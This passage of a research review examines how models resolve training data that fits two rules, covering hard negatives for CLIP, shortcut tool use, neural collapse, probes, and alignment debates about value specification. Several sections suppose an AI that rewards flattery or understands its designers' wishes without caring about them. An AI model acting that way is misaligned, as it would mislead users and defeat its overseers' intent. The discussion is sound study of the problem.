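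CLIP's training captions contain plenty of information about who is doing what to whom, but CLIP rarely needs it. If only one caption in the batch mentions both a horse and grass, those two words are enough to identify that caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption with the same words in a different order, and ordinary collections of captions hardly ever provide that contrast.

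To check this explanation, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the captions in COCO, a standard dataset with 5,000 test images. With normal captions, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of the images. This fell to 42% when they shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, and to 34% when they shuffled every word. They call the losses across models marginal, but CLIP's seem larger than that. A random guess would be right about once in 5,000 tries, so CLIP can still do most of this task without word order. Some of the loss may also come from scrambled text being unusual, rather than from the missing word order.

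Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on examples that supplied the missing contrast. For each caption in COCO's training set, they generated false versions by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases, so that "a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water" became "a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water". They also put similar-looking pictures in the same batch. Both kinds of near miss are called hard negatives. The fine-tuning took five passes through the data on a single graphics card, and they named the result NegCLIP. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of CLIP on the same data without the hard negatives.

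| Test | Chance | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what to whom | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Which description fits which object | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Original or scrambled caption (COCO) | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Original or scrambled caption (Flickr30k) | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | – | 75% | 74% | 72% |

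In the control, further training on ordinary captions raised the first two scores by only three or four points and made CLIP worse at recognising the original word order. Adding hard negatives to the same data raised the first score by 22 points over the original CLIP and slightly reduced performance on ImageNet.

The improvement on scrambled captions is less impressive than it looks, because a model can reject an ungrammatical caption such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair" without using the picture. The first test has a milder form of this problem, since a caption that describes grass eating a horse is implausible whatever the picture shows. The swapped captions in NegCLIP's training also never matched any picture, so the model could have lowered its loss partly by learning to reject odd sentences. Hard negatives can therefore introduce a new spurious correlation,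 between odd wording and not matching the picture.

### What the objective pays for word order

CLIP's training data must have contained a few accidental contrast cases, but they weren't enough. Lo (2026) helps explain why in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, which proves an upper limit on how much this kind of training rewards a model for telling swapped captions apart. "Binding" here means connecting each description to the right object, as in "a red car and a blue dog".

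The theorem covers a simplified version of the training, with one negative caption per picture. If m is the correct caption's score minus the negative's score, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The loss is close to zero when the correct caption scores much higher, and equals log 2, or about 0.69, when the scores are equal. With probability π, the negative is a deliberately swapped version of the correct caption. Otherwise it is the caption of a random scene, which has a small probability, π_impl, of containing the same words by accident.

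Giving each caption the average score of all captions with the same words turns any model that can tell swapped captions apart into a copy that can't. When a negative has the same words as the correct caption, the copy scores both equally, so its training loss is log 2. The original's loss is at least zero, so the copy's loss is higher by at most log 2. Such negatives occur with a probability of at most π + π_impl.

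When the negative has different words, suppose that the original model always scores the correct caption higher by at least Δ, and that scores for captions with the same words never differ by more than R. Averaging can shift each of the two scores by at most R, so the copy still favours the correct caption by at least Δ − 2R. Its loss is then at most e^(−(Δ − 2R)). Putting the two cases together gives

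extra loss of the copy ≤ (π + π_impl) log 2 + e^(−(Δ − 2R))

If one negative in 10,000 has the same words as the correct caption, the first term is about 0.00007. Ignoring word order adds almost nothing to the copy's loss, so training favors the original only slightly.

The second term is small only if captions with different words are very easy to tell apart. If Δ − 2R is 15, the term is negligible, but if it is 5, the term is about 0.007, which is a hundred times the first term in this example. The theorem would then allow a larger reward for binding. In Lo's simulation, the second term wasn't negligible because captions with different words weren't easy enough to tell apart. The part of the loss that depended on swapped captions still matched the theory to within 0.006.

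Lo also proves that a model that gets every swapped pair backwards has an extra loss of about π times the average margin between the two captions. When π is tiny, training barely discourages even this mistake. That may make below-chance scores such as Flava's less surprising, although the theorem doesn't establish what caused Flava's score.

Despite Lo's result, a learner with unlimited capacity that reached the exact minimum of the loss would distinguish swapped captions, because doing so would still lower the loss slightly. Real training stops short of the minimum, and limited capacity or a bias toward simple rules can easily outweigh such a small gain. The same reasoning applies to the theorem about cheese and corners in mazes, where a few contrast cases may not matter if their total effect on the score is smaller than the optimiser's error.

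Lo hasn't proved which of the nearly equal solutions training will select, or extended the theorem to thousands of negatives at once, as in CLIP. The number of negatives could matter a good deal. If one caption in a million had the same words as the correct one, a batch of 32,000 would contain such a caption about 3% of the time, so the reward for binding could be larger than the rate for single captions suggests.

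CLIP's design doesn't prevent it from binding attributes such as colours to the right objects. Lo shows that pictures and captions can be represented as lists of numbers so that every picture scores highest with its own caption, even when the set includes swapped versions. Lo also measured how far apart the text encoders of 18 models place two captions with swapped colours. The distances were only 25% to 35% of the maximum possible, given how close both captions lay to a neutral list of the same words. NegCLIP came closest to the maximum, but it also differed from the other fine-tuned models in its training data and in how much of the network was retrained. The distance was above zero in all 18 models, so the text encoders don't completely merge swapped captions, even where the final score hardly distinguishes them.

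### Are hard negatives necessary?

Newer models trained in the same way still have this weakness. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) tested 20 models from the CLIP family and from SigLIP, a later family with a similar design, on generated pictures of objects with specified colours and positions. The SigLIP models did better, but both families failed at binding colours and positions to objects. Captions that repeated an object or a colour also easily misled the models, such as "a red cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. Ignoring word order can't explain that mistake, because the wrong caption contains different words from the correct one, so a lack of swapped captions in training is unlikely to be the whole problem.

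Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, looked for useful contrast in ordinary captions. They argue that long captions are part of the problem, because a model can usually match one to its picture by checking for the individual words, without binding attributes to objects. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match, since many pictures contain a couch and something else that is red. The researchers used standard language software to extract these phrases from captions and trained SigLIP to match each phrase to its picture. During training only, they also had the model gather information from the parts of the picture most relevant to each phrase.

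The resulting model, C²LIP, improved without any artificial captions. It still depends on contrast cases. For example, a picture of a blue couch beside a red lamp acts as a negative for "a red couch". Shortening the captions makes better use of the contrast already present in ordinary pictures.

Pham and colleagues compared C²LIP with earlier models on two tests. In SugarCrepe, a model chooses between a correct caption and a fluent but false one. In SugarCrepe++, there are two correct captions with different wording, and the model must score both above the false one, which random scoring would achieve a third of the time. The table shows results for swapped words, along with accuracy on ImageNet.

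| Model | Uses hard negatives | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the version behind NegCLIP) | No | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | Yes | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| DAC-LLM | Yes | 74.6% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| SigLIP | No | 65.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| C²LIP | No | 73.1% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

DAC-LLM shows how training on hard negatives can fail. It does almost as well as NegCLIP on SugarCrepe, but on SugarCrepe++ it is no better than chance and worse than the original CLIP. It apparently learned something about the false captions in its training that doesn't carry over to a correct caption with new wording. NegCLIP improved on both tests, so hard negatives don't always fail this way, but it lost almost eight points on ImageNet. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported a loss of only three points, though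 the two ImageNet tests aren't directly comparable, since the original CLIP scored 75% on their test and 63% here.

The title *No Hard Negatives Required* is fair if it means that a model can improve without hard negatives. C²LIP, which was trained without them, made a useful but modest gain of 3.4 points on SugarCrepe over ordinary fine-tuning. NegCLIP, which was trained with them, still scored higher despite starting from a weaker model. CLIC, also trained with hard negatives, beat C²LIP on SugarCrepe++ with 59.0%, but it did poorly when Pham and colleagues tested its text encoder alone.

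The gains also depended on which distinction the phrases contained. C²LIP outperformed ordinary fine-tuning by 4.6 points when the false caption swapped descriptions, but by only 2.0 when it swapped objects. From a phrase like "a red couch", a model can learn which colour goes with the couch, but not whether the horse is eating the grass.

Some of the missing information may already be in the image encoder. Pham and colleagues connected SigLIP's unchanged image encoder to a language model trained to answer questions about pictures. The combined system scored 77.0% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 65.8% for SigLIP alone. The language model may have rejected some false captions because they were implausible, but the result suggests that SigLIP's ordinary score leaves out information that another system can use.

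### A shortcut that appears at 80%

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of contrast directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions that usually need a web search and 500 mathematics problems that usually need code to be run. They gave every factual question an added instruction to put the final answer inside special tags. This instruction was irrelevant to whether a search was needed, but in training it always appeared with questions that needed one.

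They then added the same instruction to mathematics problems. On DeepMath, a set of difficult problems, the trained model searched the web in 23.4% of cases with the instruction and 1.7% without it. A different cue, a label that looked like a web index entry, raised needless searches by 39 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of easier problems.

Yang and colleagues introduced contrast by also attaching the answer-tag instruction to some mathematics problems in training. The first column below gives the share of training examples with the instruction that were factual questions. The other columns show how many percentage points the instruction added to the search rate on mathematics problems.

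| Instruction appears with a factual question | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut was clear at 80% and above and mostly gone at 70%. The small increases at 60% and 50% were close to those in a model trained without any cue, where the instruction added 1.5 points on DeepMath and 1.8 on GSM8K.

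In the tool-use experiment, contrast cases making up 20% of the examples with the cue were too few, whereas placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels considerably changed the CoinRun agent's behaviour. One likely reason is that mistakes reduced the reward more in CoinRun. An agent that runs past the coin misses its reward, but a model can make a needless search, ignore the results and still answer the mathematics problem correctly. Because the tool-use reward depended only on the final answer, the contrast cases provided a weak training signal. The number of contrast cases matters less when getting them wrong hardly affects the score.

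Yang and colleagues also strengthened the signal by penalizing each tool call that another language model classified as unnecessary. This almost eliminated needless searches on mathematics problems, even when the cue had appeared only with factual questions in training. But they reported these results only for mathematics, so we don't know whether the model still searched when it needed to.

The type of cue also mattered, since code-like cues attached to the same factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. When the researchers attached code-like cues to the mathematics problems instead, the model didn't learn a comparable habit of running code on factual questions. During training, it had improved a great deal at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only once the model has learned to use the tool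 well.

The drop between 80% and 70% is weak evidence of a general threshold. Yang and colleagues tested these percentages with only one cue and trained one model at each setting, for just 30 steps. Models trained the same way in separate runs can follow different rules, so a few more runs might show a gradual decline instead of a sharp drop, or a sharp drop at another percentage.

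## Does a distinction the output ignores survive inside the model?

The tool-use experiment, like most of those so far, measured a model's behaviour. A model can behave as if two concepts were the same and still represent them differently in its activations. If it does, a little new training may be enough to make the output depend on the distinction; otherwise the model has to learn it from scratch.

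### Neural collapse

One line of research suggests that networks erase whatever their labels ignore. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven standard datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The loss is still above zero at that point, because a network can always become more confident. They tracked the last-layer representation, the list of numbers from which a final linear step picks the label, and found four changes that they call neural collapse:

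- Images with the same label draw together until they almost coincide with their average.
- The averages of the different classes end up equally far from the overall average and at equal angles to one another, as widely spread as possible.
- The weights of the final step line up with these averages.
- The network in effect picks the label whose average is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). For five classes, that is an angle of about 104 degrees.

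Complete collapse would remove distinctions within a label from the last layer. Suppose a classifier learned to sort answers into "good" and "bad", and the good ones included both honest praise and flattery. The praise and the flattery would sit at the same point, and no probe on that layer could separate them. But researchers measure collapse by comparing the variation within classes to the variation between them, and a very small ratio doesn't mean that the remaining variation is random.

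### Ten classes under five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into pairs without regard to meaning. Airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the five merged labels until well after it had fitted all the training images. By the usual measures, its representations collapsed into five clusters, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster.

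To find out how much information had survived, Yang and colleagues compressed the representations to two dimensions with a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. A clustering algorithm then split each of the five groups in two without using the original labels, which the researchers needed only to decide which group to call "airplane" and which to call "dog". They then trained a linear classifier on the full representations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. It identified the original ten classes in new photographs with over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the representations had merged each pair, the classifier could have scored only about 50%, even with perfect accuracy on the five merged labels.

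The ten original classes appeared in the representations before the collapse into five, and traces of them remained after 1,000 passes through the data. This is likely because a network has to recognise both airplanes and dogs to give them the same label, and the features that identify an airplane do little to identify a dog. Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network trained on four well-separated clusters of points that share two labels.

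The result held for two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not for a third, VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings. The researchers told the algorithm to look for two groups under each label, which someone who didn't suspect a missing distinction wouldn't know to do.

Perhaps the most important limit is that the pairs were arbitrary. Yang and colleagues also used a similar dataset, CIFAR-100, whose official groupings put related classes together, and there the network separated only some of the related classes. Bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, though both were separate from buses and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. The same classes were much easier to tell apart when they were grouped at random. Honest praise and flattery are probably more like crabs and lobsters than airplanes and dogs, since they can use almost the same words.

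Collapse also seems to occur mostly on the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it does not appear on test data, and that in several settings, models that collapsed more during training performed worse on test images or new tasks.

### Birds and backgrounds

Training on the merged CIFAR-10 labels did not reward the network for separating airplanes from dogs. Training on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds described earlier does reward telling the birds apart, but in about 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so the network can predict the label from the background alone. The other 5%, where the background doesn't match, are contrast cases. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

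Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on these images in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, with groups weighted as in the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 74.9%. They then replaced its final linear layer and trained only the new one, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. A leading method that trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training image reached 91.4% on the worst group.

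A new final layer can only reweight what the frozen layers provide, so those layers must already have contained the information about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. Suppose a duck adds two points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts three. The forest outweighs the duck, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". If retraining reduces the forest's effect to one point, the classification changes to "waterbird".

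In another experiment, the researchers varied how often bird and background matched in training, and tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

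When trained without contrast cases, the network misclassified most of the worst group, but it classified the same kinds of birds almost perfectly without the misleading background. The missing cases affected how the output weighed bird and background, but hardly affected the network's ability to recognise the birds. However, the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so it may have learned the relevant features there.

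Retraining only the last layer doesn't always work this well. An ImageNet classifier chose shape over texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Training a new final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network with every layer trained on those images reached 81.4%. Some of the preference for texture apparently comes from the earlier layers.

Some earlier studies had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining helped mainly when the rare groups made up a larger share of the new data than of the original training set. The final layer still has to be trained on contrast cases, even when the layers below it have already learned the distinction. The researchers had suspected neural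 collapse. If representations of the training images had collapsed onto averages dominated by the common groups, a new final layer might learn a better rule from images the network hadn't seen. They found no strong evidence of collapse on Waterbirds or three other benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

### What survives and what is lost

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, which removes the effect of pretraining. Their images, like the joined digits and vehicles described earlier, had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a different digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle underneath. The lower half determined the label. When the upper digit always agreed with the label, the networks again relied entirely on the upper digit and scored 0% on the worst group.

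A new linear layer, trained on balanced data, could still recover the lower digits and the clothes with high accuracy. It couldn't reliably recover the cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. But when the two halves were mismatched in just 1% of the training images, the new layer identified even the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. A distinction therefore seems most likely to be lost when it is hard to learn and an easier feature always matches it. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an unused property can become harder to read during training.

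In language models, it is less obvious what counts as a label. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, treats the next token as the label and measures how much activations near the end of the network vary between contexts that have the same next token. This variation made up 79–91% of the total variance in 13 of 14 models and 69% in the other. The proportion did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

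Abrahao argues that this variation is stored information rather than unfinished collapse. If the choice between two tokens of the same category depends on the context, the activations must vary within that category. A proof for this two-token case shows that the variation must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about the choice. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) earlier found that signs of neural collapse emerged as language models grew larger and were trained for longer, and that these signs were associated with better generalisation. The two results are compatible if larger models move somewhat towards collapse but remain very far from it.

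This is weaker evidence of survival than the example of airplanes and dogs. Two contexts with the same next word may still differ in which other words are likely, and a language model has to predict those probabilities too. Much of the variation that Abrahao measured may therefore affect the output.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which models did tend to ignore a distinction. They trained models on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where two different positions can allow exactly the same next moves. They then adapted the models to many small datasets that gave each position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, and checked how the models labelled other positions. The models tended to group different positions together if they allowed the same moves. A probe might still have been able to tell those positions apart, but the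 models made little use of the difference when learning a new task from a few examples.

### What a probe can miss

How strongly a network represents a feature is a poor guide to how much the feature matters. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings, through separate outputs, so both mattered equally.

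In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy property nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap without closing it. Properties that were rare in the training data also had weaker representations than equally difficult common ones.

The 2024 experiments also tested whether the weak representation mattered. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between strings with and without the hard property, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse every answer about the hard property without changing any about the easy one, and it took a smaller change to the activations than reversing the answers about the easy property. But when the researchers kept only the two directions with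 the most variance, the network could only guess at the hard property, so someone who studied only the largest patterns in the activations would have missed a feature that controlled one of the outputs.

A feature can also be easy to read from a model's activations but have little effect on its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's task doesn't require. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this in tiny transformers that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing this information from the activations had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs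 by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Further interventions suggested that the model still uses depth to help determine where it directs its attention.

The result also depends on which layer researchers examine. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

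*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) looks for similar gaps in larger language models by comparing a probe's accuracy on questions about cause and effect with the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answers. It counts a causal direction as encoded only if the probe's answer reverses when a small change to the question reverses the correct answer, and if control probes do no better than chance. It found that models can encode the right direction without expressing it in their answers. The changed questions help rule out a probe that merely reads the wording, but they don't show whether changing the representation the probe reads would change the model's answer.

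In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, into smaller features and removed some of them. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in a truth probe were also among those the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups reversed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed about 6%.

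## Does pretraining on human text already settle the ambiguous cases?

Pretraining may already lead a language model to favour one of two concepts that the ratings can't separate, such as helping and pleasing, because people often write about flattery, lies and bad advice.

### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly fail to make a distinction that is trivial for humans.

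Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that a machine can tell two things apart without knowing which of them belongs in a category. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. It later encounters a molecular smiley face. One rule groups it with the smiles and another groups it with the cats, and both rules fit every label. The machine could distinguish faces from molecules perfectly and still have no evidence about where the molecule belongs.

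Yudkowsky also calculates that there are 2^65,536 black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. Learning from labelled examples therefore depends almost entirely on inductive bias. The count is correct, but it doesn't show that a machine's bias will differ from a person's. A preference for simple rules, for instance, makes nearly all of those sortings very unlikely.

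The essay's other argument is harder to answer. People reject the molecular smiley face because of what they want smiles for, and a new kind of case can depend on values that never mattered before. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. A machine could not learn from photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case never affected a label, and the people who labelled the photographs would not have drawn the distinction either.

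Even a perfectly learned category could be the wrong goal. A machine that knew exactly which expressions count as smiles might fix people's faces in a permanent smile. This is closer to a training signal that rewards the wrong thing than to one that fails to distinguish between two concepts, because labels for smiles would count a forced smile as a success.

### Would other minds find the same concepts?

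If labels settle so little, a machine will share our categories only if something else leads it to them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the physical world may do so. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the idea into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system.
- People's everyday concepts are these summaries.
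- Many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones.

In a box of bouncing balls, small uncertainties about the balls' positions grow with every collision, until nobody can predict where each ball will be. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so any mind that makes predictions about the box has a reason to track them. If concepts such as "tree" or "person" are like these quantities, a machine could learn them without being told where their boundaries lie.

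In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it fails badly, a powerful AI's concepts may be so alien that no instruction in human terms would reliably translate into them, and he would then find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He gives that view a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than Wentworth's summary of his position. He expects an AI to share some human concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, fewer about actions, and the fewest "reflective" concepts, which depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. He also counts human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) as reflective.

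Another commenter points out that predicting people also depends on what goes on inside them, so a good model of people should represent their values. This seems a strong reply for language models, since people wrote most of the text these models learn to predict. For example, whether an explanation is easy to understand affects what a reader writes next. Wentworth later accepts that an AI might learn "easy for a human to understand" in order to predict humans, but he wouldn't expect it to use the concept in its own thinking as a human does. If he is right, a model could represent a value without acting on it.

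The natural abstraction hypothesis is still hard to test. In 2021, Wentworth wrote that researchers lacked the tools to do so. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved formal versions of several of his results in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), but also criticised his research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

### Understanding a value and caring about it

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was evidence that one part of alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. Barnett agrees that they always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But they also expected those values to be hard to specify in a form that people could use. In one of their illustrations of this difficulty, Mickey Mouse tells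 a magical broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because the instruction left out everything else Mickey cared about.

GPT-4 rarely made that kind of mistake. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Barnett concluded that such a model would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared whether an outcome was good.

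The usual reply is that getting an AI to care about what people want was always harder than getting it to understand what they want. MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares the problem to people using contraceptives even though they know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction. An AI could likewise work out exactly what its designers wanted and have no motive to provide it.

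In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that GPT-4 might only predict human morality, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the ordinary way. Looking back on his original post a year later, he put more weight on behaviour. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, whereas in the older thought experiments they followed instructions too literally.

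Barnett is right that this is evidence about more than understanding. A model that does what users mean is using the distinction between what they said and what they wanted, at least in ordinary situations. But training provides the most guidance in those situations. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so its behaviour can't show what pretraining alone had settled. The two sides also seem to mean different things by "human values". A model can learn from text what people say they value, but nobody has written down what they would value after much longer reflection.

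### Fine-tuning on sentences that fit two rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a narrower question in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on data that fit two rules to see which rule it adopted and whether more pretraining changed the result.

For "Learning Which Features Matter" (2020), Warstadt et al. trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also used the publicly released RoBERTa-base, which had been trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples whose labels fit both a linguistic rule and a surface rule.

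One linguistic rule was that the main verb must end in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" passes, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" fails, because its "-ing" verb is not the main one. A surface rule might be that the sentence must contain "the". In the ambiguous training data, every sentence satisfied both rules or neither. Each test sentence satisfied only one of them, and the test sentences had different structures from the training sentences. Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features produced 20 such tasks.

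Warstadt and colleagues scored the models from −1 (always following the surface rule) to 1 (always following the linguistic rule). They also replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with contrast cases that supported the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Preference with no contrast cases | Contrast cases at which the linguistic rule overtook |
|---|---|---|
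| 1 million | Surface | Never fully, even with 100 |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Mixed | Already partway there with none |

Even RoBERTa-base often chose the surface rule, depending on the features involved. The models mostly ignored sentence length but relied heavily on capitalisation. When the linguistic rule concerned irregular past-tense verbs and the surface rule concerned capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 contrast cases to switch to the linguistic rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. When the surface rule was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually chose the linguistic rule without any contrast cases.

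Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on data that fit only one rule. Most models learned the linguistic rules almost perfectly, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four. Because these controls involved fine-tuning, they show that the distinctions were easy to learn, which is slightly weaker than showing that they were already in the activations. Still, on these tasks, models could learn a linguistic distinction after somewhere between 1 million and 100 million words of pretraining, but needed more than 1 billion to favor it when the data fit both rules.

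The models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages, and the researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets. There was only one RoBERTa-base, so another training run might have given somewhat different results. Still, the broad trend appeared across all the amounts of pretraining, and it helps explain why the number of contrast cases a model needs varies so much.

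### Ambiguous prompts

People can also give a language model examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. One labelled sentence from each class can't show which feature determines the label, but further examples or a clear instruction can.

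People were almost perfect when given a clear instruction, and the largest models trained on human feedback came close. Other models did poorly, including the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. When shown up to 20 examples instead of a clear instruction, the best model beat the human participants, though it still needed more examples than an ideal reasoner would. Human feedback helped the large models but made a smaller one worse, so neither size nor feedback was enough alone.

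People had one bias that the models had not picked up from pretraining on human text. When the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, and not on the other feature, people answered every question correctly without being told which feature mattered. Negation apparently stood out to them as the likely point of the exercise.

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on just 272 ambiguous prompts from four tasks and tested it on the other two, where it caught up with the model trained on human feedback. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference. The model could probably already recognise the features, and the fine-tuning taught it to use the examples in the prompt to choose between them.

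Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used real text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. One prompt contained positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, followed by a case such as a positive restaurant review. Both versions of GPT-3 they tested showed a strong bias towards labelling by sentiment rather than topic. But when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. That version also had different pretraining data, so instruction training may not explain all of the difference.

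Neither version had a clear preference between toxicity and other features of a comment, such as its length or which religion it mentioned. Toxicity is the closest feature in these experiments to a human value. It didn't become the default rule, even though people often write about insults and abuse.

Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule. The table shows how often the instruction-trained model followed that rule on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In the last column, half of the prompt's 16 examples were contrast cases.

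| Less usual rule | Ambiguous examples only | Descriptive labels | Instruction | Half contrast cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Length of the second sentence | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Shared words | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

Descriptive labels worked extremely well for the type of text, better than eight contrast cases, but they didn't help with length or shared words. Pretraining may have given the model a concept of fiction that a single word could evoke, but no equally easily evoked concept of two sentences that share their words. Although the contrast cases ruled out the usual rule, the model still followed it about half the time or more for three of the four features.

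### Do larger models still need to be told?

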